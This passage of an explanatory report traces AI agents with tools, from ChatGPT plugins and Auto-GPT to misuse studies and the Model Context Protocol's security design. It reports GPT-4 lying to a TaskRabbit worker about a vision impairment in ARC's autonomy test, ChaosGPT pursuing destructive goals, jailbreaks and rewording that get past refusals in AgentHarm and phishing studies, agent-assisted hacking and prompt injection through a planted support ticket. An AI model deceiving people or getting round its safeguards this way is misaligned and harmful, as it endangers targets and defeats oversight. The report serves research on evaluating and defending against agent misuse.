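Iqbal and colleagues recommend that a platform host the plugins' code so that it can review every update. They also recommend that it grant each plugin specific permissions, as phones do for apps, and isolate plugins from one another, with a defined channel for sharing data. On OpenAI's platform, all the plugins in a conversation shared the same text. This made it easy to combine a flight search with a hotel search, but it also gave each plugin access to what the user had told the others.

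The study is mostly about hijacking and untrustworthy developers. It treats users as attackers only when they try to crash a plugin's server, and its list doesn't include users who use a working plugin to harm people outside the system.

### GPT-4 with search and purchasing tools

OpenAI had already reported a test of this second kind in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with GPT-4 nine days before the plugins. The report includes a *system card*, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. One tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching scientific papers, looking up chemicals and checking whether a supplier sold them, then asked it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The prompt used ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation.

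With the tools, the tester found alternatives that were for sale. GPT-4 alone could have suggested some names, but it could not have checked a catalogue, and according to the system card, GPT-4 often got technical details wrong. The tester started with a harmless drug, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the same approach to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds.

The tester then tried to buy one of the chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier knew that the tester worked at a university or had made a mistake.

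This was a single demonstration, and OpenAI says it chose the system card's examples to illustrate particular risks. OpenAI gives no success rate for it and no comparison run without tools. Even so, the conclusion was unusual for an official document of the time. OpenAI wrote that powerful systems "should be evaluated and adversarially tested in context", because people use models as parts of larger systems. A model that is safe to release as a chatbot may need to be tested again when someone connects it to a catalogue and an order form.

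The system card also describes a test of autonomy by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop where it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud computing account and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down.

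The model failed at the task, though ARC tested early versions and could not train them for it. The model did complete some individual steps. In one, it persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT as free software on 30 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release, which let anyone with an API key try something similar. The user entered a role and up to five goals, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. At each step GPT-4 wrote its reasoning, a plan, some criticism of the plan and one command. The program ran the command, which might search the web, save a file or run code, and gave the result back to the model. By default the user approved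 each step, but a "continuous" mode removed the approvals.

BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a much shorter program built around a to-do list. The model carried out the first task on the list, added new tasks based on the result, and then put the list in order, using a separate prompt for each step. The original version had no tools for acting on the internet, so it mostly produced plans and text.

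In April an anonymous user ran Auto-GPT in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, with goals that included destroying humanity and achieving immortality. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, read about a Soviet nuclear bomb and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. Beyond that, it only posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended the account.

Agents with ordinary goals usually stalled too. They repeated completed steps, lost track of earlier results once the record no longer fit in the prompt, or kept adding tasks without finishing any. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that models also commonly tried to use tools they did not have, and that such basic errors often limited agents with malicious goals as well.

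ChaosGPT is weak evidence about the danger from people with more modest aims. Web searches could not have led it to destroy humanity, and it had no way to measure its progress. Defrauding a stranger is a much shorter task, and the fraudster can easily tell when it has worked.

### Long tasks and many targets

Small error rates do a lot of damage over a long task. If an agent has the same probability *p* of getting each step right, and a task has *n* steps, the agent completes it with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps:

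0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time fails at almost two thirds of its 20-step tasks. Raising that figure to 99% more than doubles the share of tasks it completes.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task. Real agents can sometimes recover, because the model can read the result of a failed step. If the agent noticed every failure and could retry that step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would complete 95% of its tasks. But one error can also cause others. An agent that misreads a web page at step 3 may base the next 17 steps on the mistake.

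For someone with many possible targets, failure matters much less. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With a success rate of only 1% and 300 targets:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Ana needs her one email to reach Ben, but a fraudster sending false invoices to 300 companies doesn't care which of them pays. Together, the two formulas show that even an unreliable agent can be useful to the fraudster. An agent that gets each step right 79% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 100 attempts, which is enough for the 300-target example.

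This second calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful. If all 300 companies use the same email filter and it recognises the message, all 300 attempts fail. In the extreme case where the attempts either all succeed or all fail, the chance of any success stays at 1%, however many targets there are. The formula also assumes that failures have no consequences. If the email provider closes the fraudster's account after ten attempts, the chance of a success falls to about 10%.

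It also depends on the operator having enough money and attention for the attempts. A person who approved 20 steps for each of 300 targets would have to click 6,000 times. Auto-GPT's continuous mode removed that work, so it mattered more to people with many targets than to people with one task they cared about.

### Function calling

Early agents wrote their actions in ordinary text, and software had to extract the tool's name and arguments. A misplaced bracket or an invented tool could end the run. In *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023), OpenAI announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to avoid these errors. They detect when a request needs one of the developer's functions and reply with a JSON call like the ones in Ana's task.

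The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this was effectively ReAct's pattern, run by the developer's own code. The training made that pattern more dependable. If four out of five failures in the 95% example came from badly formed calls, eliminating those would raise each step's reliability to 99% and the success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%, though errors of judgment would remain. The LessWrong post predicted that the change would make agents much more viable, but it offered no measurements.

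The same day, OpenAI cut the price of text sent to GPT-3.5 by a quarter, to $0.0015 per 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). At the new rates, an agent that read 3,000 tokens and wrote 200 at each of 20 steps would have cost about ten cents per run, so the 300 attempts in the earlier example would have cost about $30.

Function calling also changed who controlled the checks. OpenAI had required plugin developers to ask for confirmation before a request that might change something. With function calling, it only advised developers to ask before their software sent an email, posted online or bought something. It also warned them about prompt injection through a tool's output and suggested using only trusted tools. Developers had good reason to follow this advice when building products for other people, but an operator who meant harm could ignore it. OpenAI no longer ran the software that carried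 out the model's calls, though it could still train the model to refuse, watch the traffic and close accounts.

### Why function calling outlasted the plugin store

In November 2023, OpenAI launched GPTs, versions of ChatGPT customised for a particular purpose. According to *Introducing GPTs* (2023), anyone could make one without writing code, by giving it instructions and files and choosing its built-in tools. Developers could also add *actions*, which connected a GPT to an outside API. Actions worked much like plugins and could reuse a plugin's manifest, but the GPT combined them with instructions for a specific job. OpenAI set up new systems to review GPTs for fraud and other violations, and let users choose whether to send their data to an outside API.

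Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on the day of the launch. According to an announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024, but could continue existing ones until 9 April. Zapier's connector closed along with the other plugins. By then, the store had a little over 1,000 plugins, while users had made hundreds of thousands of GPTs.

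OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in a 2023 interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning not enough people wanted them. OpenAI later had the interview taken down. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison wrote that he used OpenAI's own browsing and code tools every day but had not stuck with any outside plugin. He quoted the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer the model through a chat.

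That explanation applies to someone with a single task. Booking one table through a chatbot saves little or no time. A program that has to make a thousand bookings or send a thousand emails has no use for a website's buttons, but it benefits greatly from a model that can fill in the fields. Function calling served such programs. A developer could describe any function to the model and start using it the same day, without a plugin store, a partner company or a user willing to browse a catalogue.

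OpenAI revived the plugin name in July 2026, when a Plugin Directory replaced ChatGPT's App Directory, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs in favour of the new plugins. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for Enterprise customers.

The new plugins combine written instructions with connections to outside apps. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, plugins that handle private data or make changes should have users sign in through OAuth, under the rules of MCP. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes controls similar to the permissions Iqbal and colleagues recommended in 2023, including settings for which actions an app may take and which need approval. Users can also have ChatGPT run a task every hour, or whenever someone edits a document or replies in a thread.

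## 2023 to 2024: the first experiments on misuse by agents with tools

OpenAI's tester used GPT-4 with tools to find and buy chemicals, but nobody tried the same task without the tools. Between April 2023 and December 2024, other researchers ran more systematic experiments on chemistry, hacking, phishing and agents' willingness to carry out harmful requests. Most compared the agent with a baseline, such as the same model without tools, a weaker model or a human expert.

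The models in these experiments, mainly GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their success rates are best read as a minimum for what agents can do in December 2026. Their refusal rates are a poor guide to current models, which may refuse more or less often because developers change safety training between releases.

### Chemistry: Coscientist and ChemCrow

Coscientist, an agent built at Carnegie Mellon University, let GPT-4 search the web, run Python code, search equipment manuals and run experiments. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) asked Coscientist to plan the synthesis of seven common compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen. They graded each plan from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark, and gave the same task to several models without web search, including GPT-4.

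GPT-4 with search got full marks in every trial for four of the seven compounds and was the only system to pass the ibuprofen task. For two very common compounds, some models did better without search, possibly because they could already answer from their training data.

Coscientist also carried out two standard reactions on a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Its first program used the wrong command for a heating module that was newer than GPT-4's training data. The agent consulted the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis detected the intended product of each reaction. People moved the sample plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

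In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes tested whether the agent would help make illegal drugs and chemical weapons. In four of 11 cases, it produced a synthesis plan and then consulted the equipment documentation. It refused the other seven, but five of them only after a web search returned more information about the substance.

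Search therefore helped the agent recognise danger as well as plan. Boiko and colleagues warn that this is weak protection, because a user can disguise the request or falsely claim authorisation, and a search may reveal nothing about an unknown compound. They made none of the substances, so the 36% measures the agent's willingness, not whether its plans would have worked. They also did not compare the agent with GPT-4 alone, so the test cannot show how much the tools added.

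ChemCrow, a second chemistry agent, had 18 tools and used ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), Bran, Cox and colleagues had it plan and run the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts on IBM's cloud-connected laboratory robot. When the robot's software rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the software accepted it, which is a job that usually needs a person.

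Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. They strongly preferred ChemCrow's answers, which were more accurate and more complete, but rated the two about equally for quality of reasoning. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks that it could answer from memory. When a language model graded the same work, it scored GPT-4's fluent answers higher and missed errors that the chemists caught.

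ChemCrow stops if a request involves a controlled chemical. Bran and colleagues argue that it needs no extensive safeguards beyond such checks, because its risks are similar to those of the separate tools. An expert with those tools could probably get the same results without the agent. But Bran and colleagues also say that ChemCrow lowers the barrier for non-experts, and someone who could not have used the tools separately gains much more from it than an expert does. An operator with a copy of the code could also remove the check on controlled chemicals, just as they could remove an approval window.

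### Hacking test websites and published flaws

Hacking is easier to score than chemistry, because an attack on a test system either reaches its goal or doesn't. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built 15 websites in a sandbox, each with a different vulnerability. They rated the vulnerabilities from easy to hard and set a goal for each, such as stealing private user data. The agent ran on LangChain and had a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and six public documents about web security. It had ten minutes per attempt, and nobody told it which vulnerability to look for.

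Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Fang, Bindu and colleagues, tested an agent on flaws in real software instead of the purpose-built websites used earlier. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The researchers reproduced 15 of these in a sandbox, 14 from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and one from an academic paper. They gave the agent, which also ran on LangChain, the published description of each flaw.

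| | Test websites | Published vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the agent's code | As little as 85 lines | 91 lines |
| GPT-4, at least one success in five attempts | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 86.7% (13 of 15) |
| GPT-4, average per attempt | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5, at least one success in five attempts | 6.7% | 0% |
| Eight open models | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated cost per success with GPT-4 | $9.81 | $8.80 |
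| Estimated cost of a human expert | $80 | $25 |

The first two rows of GPT-4's results show how uneven its ability was. If all the test websites had been equally hard, a 42.7% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in five attempts on about 94% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.427)⁵ ≈ 0.94

The actual figure was 73.3%, because GPT-4 succeeded every time on two websites and never on four others. Retrying helped when an attack had failed by chance, but not when GPT-4 lacked the skill to carry it out.

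The weaker models often failed at basic tool use. OpenChat 3.5, an open model, attempted the right kind of attack 25.3% of the time but could not use the website's responses to complete it. GPT-4's success rate over five attempts fell to 13% without the documents and detailed instructions in its scaffold, and removing either one alone made it fail on every hard website.

In the second study, GPT-4's success depended mostly on having the published description of each vulnerability. Without it, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%), although it correctly identified five. Fang and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to pick one type of attack and try variations on it without going back to consider another.

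### How far the hacking results can be trusted

Each study tested only 15 cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 45% to 92% for the test websites and about 60% to 98% for the published vulnerabilities. The cases were also not a random sample of software, since the second study included only open-source programs whose flaws the researchers could reproduce. The difference between models is much more certain than the exact percentages, because 13 successes against none is very unlikely to be chance. Two widely used security scanners also scored zero in the second study, but this comparison is less informative because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and they cannot carry out an attack by themselves.

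GPT-4 may also have had access to the answers. Of the 15 published vulnerabilities, 11 became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of those (82%), so it had not memorised them. But the agent could search the web, where someone might already have posted a working attack. Fang and colleagues reply in part that many disclosures do not include step-by-step instructions. The 7% success rate without the vulnerability descriptions does not settle the question, because removing the descriptions also removed the words an agent would search for. The paper does not report a run with web search switched off, which would have helped.

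Real attackers can search the web too, so the objection matters less to the owner of an unpatched website than to someone predicting how an agent would do against a flaw nobody has described.

Both papers withhold their prompts, so other researchers could not easily check the results. OpenAI had asked for this for the second paper, and Fang and colleagues offered to share the prompts on request. Withholding the prompts makes misuse harder, but it also leaves out an important part of the experiment, because the first study found that detailed instructions made a large difference.

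None of the sandboxed systems had a defender who might notice an attack and block it. Successful attacks on the test websites averaged as many as 48 tool calls, depending on the type of flaw, which would give an attentive defender many chances to stop them. The most realistic trial used about 50 real websites that the researchers chose because they looked old and poorly maintained. GPT-4 found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information.

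The $9.81 estimate comes from websites that all had a flaw. At the study's average of $4.19 per run, trying each of the 50 real sites once would cost about $210 for a single discovery. The human cost figures are also rough, since they rest on the researchers' estimates of how long an expert would take. Fang and colleagues say the comparison is meant only to provide intuition. It does support their broader point about scale, because an operator can run many copies of an agent at once but cannot easily hire many experts.

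### Automated spear phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on people rather than software. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient. The agent searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile, composed and sent an email, and recorded whether the person clicked the link. GPT-4o did most of the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

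The researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups. Among those who received an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct before sending. The links led only to a survey, and the researchers later told all the volunteers the study's true purpose.

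Each group had about 25 people, which was enough to show that the automated emails did much better than the spam, but not that they were as good as the experts' email. With groups this small, the true click rates for the automated and expert emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. This comparison fairly reflects the choice facing someone with thousands of targets, but it doesn't show how the AI would do against an expert who spent half an hour on each person.

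The volunteers were easier targets than strangers would be. They had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the tool find the right person, and they expected marketing emails. A click is also only the first step in a real fraud. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked a link or claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen the email.

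The researchers took about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, though they timed this on only four targets. With the tool, checking and correcting took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email. In an eight-hour day, one person could therefore reach about 14 targets by hand or 179 with the tool. The fully automated version needed no human time per target and cost about four cents an email.

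Having people check the emails did not measurably improve the results. Reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, but most changes affected only a word or two. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and profiled the wrong person in 4%. An operator could skip human review with little effect on the results, and so get the combination of autonomy and scale that Auto-GPT's users had hoped for in 2023.

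Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues explicitly asked for a phishing email, but simple rewording got round the refusals. The researchers point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one can differ only in the sender's intentions, so a model that refused every suspicious email would also refuse many honest ones. They withheld their full prompt.

Language models could also help recipients detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in a busy inbox.

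### AgentHarm: will an agent agree to do harm?

The hacking and phishing studies show what agents could do once someone had got them to comply. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether agents would comply with harmful requests and how well they could carry them out. The benchmark came from the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and academic researchers. It has 110 base tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, which makes 440 in all.

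A typical task requires several tool calls in the right order, such as finding a seller, reading a web page and sending an email. The tools are simulated and return prepared answers, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. Each correct step earns points under written rules, and a language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent normally scores close to zero if it refuses, or if it agrees but does the task badly.

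The researchers tested 15 models, first with a plain request and then with a *jailbreak*, a piece of text designed to get round a model's refusals. They used one jailbreak, originally written for chatbots, with only small changes. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
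| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 83.7% | 6.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused, even without a jailbreak. The jailbreak removed most refusals by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with it than without.

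To check whether the jailbreak left models too confused to finish harmful tasks, the researchers wrote a harmless version of each task for comparison. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks with the jailbreak and 82.0% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the harmful tasks, at 84.2% compared with 89.9% on the harmless ones.

The study also compared agents with chatbots, giving the chatbots similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests as a chatbot but 50.0% as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% as a chatbot and 88.6% as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training had concentrated on chat and did not fully carry over to tool use. Similarly, Heiding and colleagues found that no model ever refused to research a phishing target.

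A standing instruction to refuse malicious requests made some models much more likely to refuse them. With this instruction, GPT-4o refused 89.4% of jailbroken requests, up from 13.6%. A company can use such an instruction to protect a product it runs itself. The instruction does not protect against misuse by operators who access a model through an API, because those operators write the standing instructions.

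The imitation tools make the benchmark safe and cheap to run. Running the 264 public test tasks with GPT-4o cost at most about $4. The imitation tools also make the tasks easier than in real life, where a seller may not reply and a website may block the agent. The researchers describe the tasks as proxies for harm and say that the benchmark measures only basic abilities. All the prompts are in English, and the user sends only one message, so a persistent operator might do better than the scores indicate.

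### Combining models that are each safe

AgentHarm tests one model at a time, as developers generally did before a release. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue that this misses an important route to misuse. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless in itself with an easy part that is harmful. A leading model can do the difficult part but refuses the harmful one. Someone can then give the harmful part to a weaker model with little safety training, which could not have managed the difficult part itself.

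The paper states this as a simple game. The adversary has a set of models *M*. In each round *n*, the adversary chooses a model *mₙ* from the set and a prompt *xₙ*, using everything the models have written so far, and receives an output:

oₙ = mₙ(xₙ)

A test *r* equals 1 if an output is harmful in the way the adversary wants, and 0 otherwise. The adversary wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1.

A safety test of a single model is the same game with only one model in *M*. The leading model passes because it never produces a harmful output, and the weaker model passes because it lacks the skill to carry out the harmful task. Both results can be correct, yet the adversary can still win by combining the two models. The adversary doesn't need a jailbreak, so even a model that refuses every harmful request can contribute.

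The largest experiment used 300 tasks that each required working code with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the leading models tested, scored 0% when used alone.

| Weaker model | Best score alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |

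The "alone" results include a version in which the weaker model did both parts of the task, so dividing up the work does not explain the gains. The Llama 2 70B result, which the paper highlights, is the largest increase, and Mixtral already managed a quarter of the tasks without help. In a second experiment, on 130 requests for hacking scripts, the best combination succeeded on 21.5%, and no single model exceeded 10.8%. Here the weaker model came up with the harmless tasks for the leading model, so nobody had to divide the work by hand.

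GPT-4 is a questionable judge, given that ChemCrow's automated grader had scored fluent answers above correct ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They argue that they did not tune anything to raise the grader's scores, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be an artefact of grading. The tasks were also artificial, since another language model had written them.

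A more practical objection is that an adversary could jailbreak the leading model instead. Jones and colleagues accept that a better jailbreak might beat their combinations on some tasks. But while developers can make jailbreaks harder, they can't stop a model from helping with the harmless part of a harmful project unless it refuses ordinary programming requests, which would make it useless to everyone else.

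Orchestration frameworks make this kind of division easier, because one program can send different steps to different companies' models. Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own model, which may look like routine work. Testing a model before release cannot fully solve the problem, because models released later will create new combinations. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test models in combination and repeat the tests for as long as a model is in use.

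### Newer tests and newer models

The Fang studies did not cover unpublished flaws or attacks with many connected stages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents shared information and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. A team can divide different types of attack among its members, which helps because a single agent tends to stick to its first idea. The UK AI Security Institute now runs multi-step cyber exercises, which are closer to a real intrusion than tests of a single flaw on a single website. In the GTG-1002 espionage operation of 2025, the operators used agents against real organisations, which provided evidence that sandbox tests could not.

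Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the 2024 phishing emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of AI-written emails from 2023. Their click-rate test leaves later models limited room to score higher, because many volunteers may never have opened the message. Trials that follow targets beyond the first click would show more.

AgentHarm describes memorising its public tasks as unlikely to help a model much, but keeps 30% of its tasks private as a precaution, for testing future models. In 2024, harm scores on the private and public tasks were similar, at 45.3% and 48.4% for GPT-4o. If a newer model scored much lower on the public tasks than on the private ones, this would suggest that it had learned to refuse the published tasks without becoming safer in general.

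Of these results, the one on combining models depends least on which models were tested. The success rate generally rose when either model in the pair improved. With Claude 3 Opus as the stronger model, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B raised the rate from 4.0% to 42.7%. The downloadable models of 2026 are far more capable than either version of Llama 2, so an operator can do more of a harmful task on their own hardware and rely less on a closely monitored model.

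## Late 2024 to 2026: a common protocol for tools

For the agents in these early experiments, builders had connected each tool specially. Function calling had standardised how a model requests a tool, but not how the application around the model connects to the service behind it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for that connection. Anthropic's main competitors adopted it within about a year, and the public tools that developers built for it gave researchers extensive evidence of what people were equipping agents to do.

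### 10,000 connectors or 520

When it launched MCP, Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Suppose that 20 AI applications all need to work with the same 500 services. If developers write a separate connector for every pair, they need

20 × 500 = 10,000

With a shared protocol, each application needs one piece of software that speaks it, and so does each service:

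20 + 500 = 520

Adding one more service then takes one new connector instead of 20.

The example exaggerates the saving, because few applications need all 500 services. LangChain's ready-made integrations had also already spared many programmers the work. But those integrations were written for LangChain, whereas an MCP connector works in any application that supports the protocol.

### Hosts, clients and servers

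The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three pieces of software. The *host* is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools and can also supply reusable prompts and data, such as the contents of a file. The host contains a separate *client* to manage its connection to each server.

Suppose Ana's assistant is a host connected to a calendar server and a mail server. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and arguments of every tool it offers. The host merges the lists and gives them to the model. When the model asks for `find_busy_times`, the client for the calendar server sends a message like this one, shortened here:

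```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_busy_times",
    "arguments": {
      "people": ["ana@example.org", "ben@example.org"],
      "from": "2026-12-08T09:00",
      "to": "2026-12-08T17:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The server queries the calendar's API and sends back the result, which the host adds to the conversation. The model's role is the same as in function calling, but whoever wrote the calendar server did not need to know which model or application would use it, and the developer of Ana's assistant may never have heard of the server.

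Developers who connect their software through the Model Context Protocol may not know each other, but they have to trust each other to some extent. The protocol's specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Servers must check their inputs and limit how often clients can call them. Hosts must treat a server's hints about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. But the specification only recommends letting a person refuse any tool call and showing users the arguments before sending them, so a developer can leave out both and still comply.

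### Local and remote connections

A local server runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the host. It gets any credentials it needs from settings on that computer, and it may be able to read the user's files. A remote server runs elsewhere, usually serves many people and communicates over the web.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes access control optional for remote servers and recommends OAuth for those that use it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification had the same rule. With OAuth, Ana approves access on a login page, as she did for her mailbox. Her client finds that page by sending a request without a token. The MCP server refuses the request and points the client to the server that issues tokens. The token the client then receives names this MCP server.

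The MCP server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it, and it must use a separate credential for the calendar service instead of passing on Ana's token. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for one service could try it on others, and the calendar's logs might attribute requests to the wrong software.

Even with these rules, a server that connects many clients to another company's service can give access to the wrong client. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this happens. The server uses one identity with the other company for all its clients, and the company's login page remembers that a user has already approved that identity. If an attacker registers a client and the user clicks the attacker's link, the page may skip asking for approval, and the attacker gets the user's access. To prevent this, the server must ask the user to approve each client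 separately.

Nik Kale, an engineer who builds agent systems for companies, cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) adds that the protocol requires no authentication by default, but the scan's count does not show how many of those services lacked it.

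### Rivals adopt the protocol

OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, four months after its launch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. OpenAI first added MCP to its Agents SDK and planned to add it to ChatGPT's desktop app. By December, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had also adopted MCP.

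On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new organization. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft as its other top-tier members. Membership at that level cost $350,000, according to Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Companies that build on MCP no longer depend on a standard that a competitor owns. The donation did not change who maintains the protocol, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

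At the time of the transfer, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads above 400 million. As with LangChain's downloads, these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users. In July 2026, a Microsoft vice-president said MCP had let the company's agent platform go from dozens of integrations to thousands.

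### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until that month, a remote connection began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session number that the client had to include in every later request. This was awkward for popular services, which run many copies of a server. Each client had to keep returning to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share session records.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, published in May, removed the introductions and the sessions. This made the protocol *stateless*, meaning that every request carries all the information the protocol needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.

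| | Before | Since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Client and server introduce themselves, then may share a session | Each request includes the protocol version and what the client can do |
| Remembering earlier calls | The server can link them through the session | The server issues a *handle*, such as a basket number, and the model includes it in later calls |
| Asking the user something mid-call | The server asks over an open connection | The server returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
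| Seeing which tool a request is for | Software has to read the body of the message | The tool's name also appears in a header, outside the body |

The handle matters most for security. The old session number was sent in a header that was not passed to the model. A handle is part of the conversation, which helps the model pass it from one tool to another but also exposes it to anyone who can read or influence the conversation. In Kale's example, an attacker obtains a handle from someone else's agent by planting instructions in a support ticket.

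Kale argues that the revision moves security work from the protocol to developers. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise tells teams running servers that they can no longer rely on the protocol to maintain the session. The official guidance makes them responsible for checking that each handle belongs to the person using it. A server with logins must verify every request and never accept a handle as proof of identity. It should also store each handle under the user's verified ID, so that a stolen handle is useless to anyone else.

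Kale's description of a stolen handle as a valid credential therefore applies only to servers that skip this check or have no logins. Attackers could steal session numbers too, and the official guidance still covers that risk for older versions. But the protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, so a developer who forgets the check gets no error message.

The revision also means that a company that used to inspect an agent's traffic at the start of a session now has to inspect every call. Servers can also send interactive pages for the host to display, and Kale warns that an attacker might store a malicious script in one. The host shows these pages in an isolated frame, and developers can review the page templates in advance.

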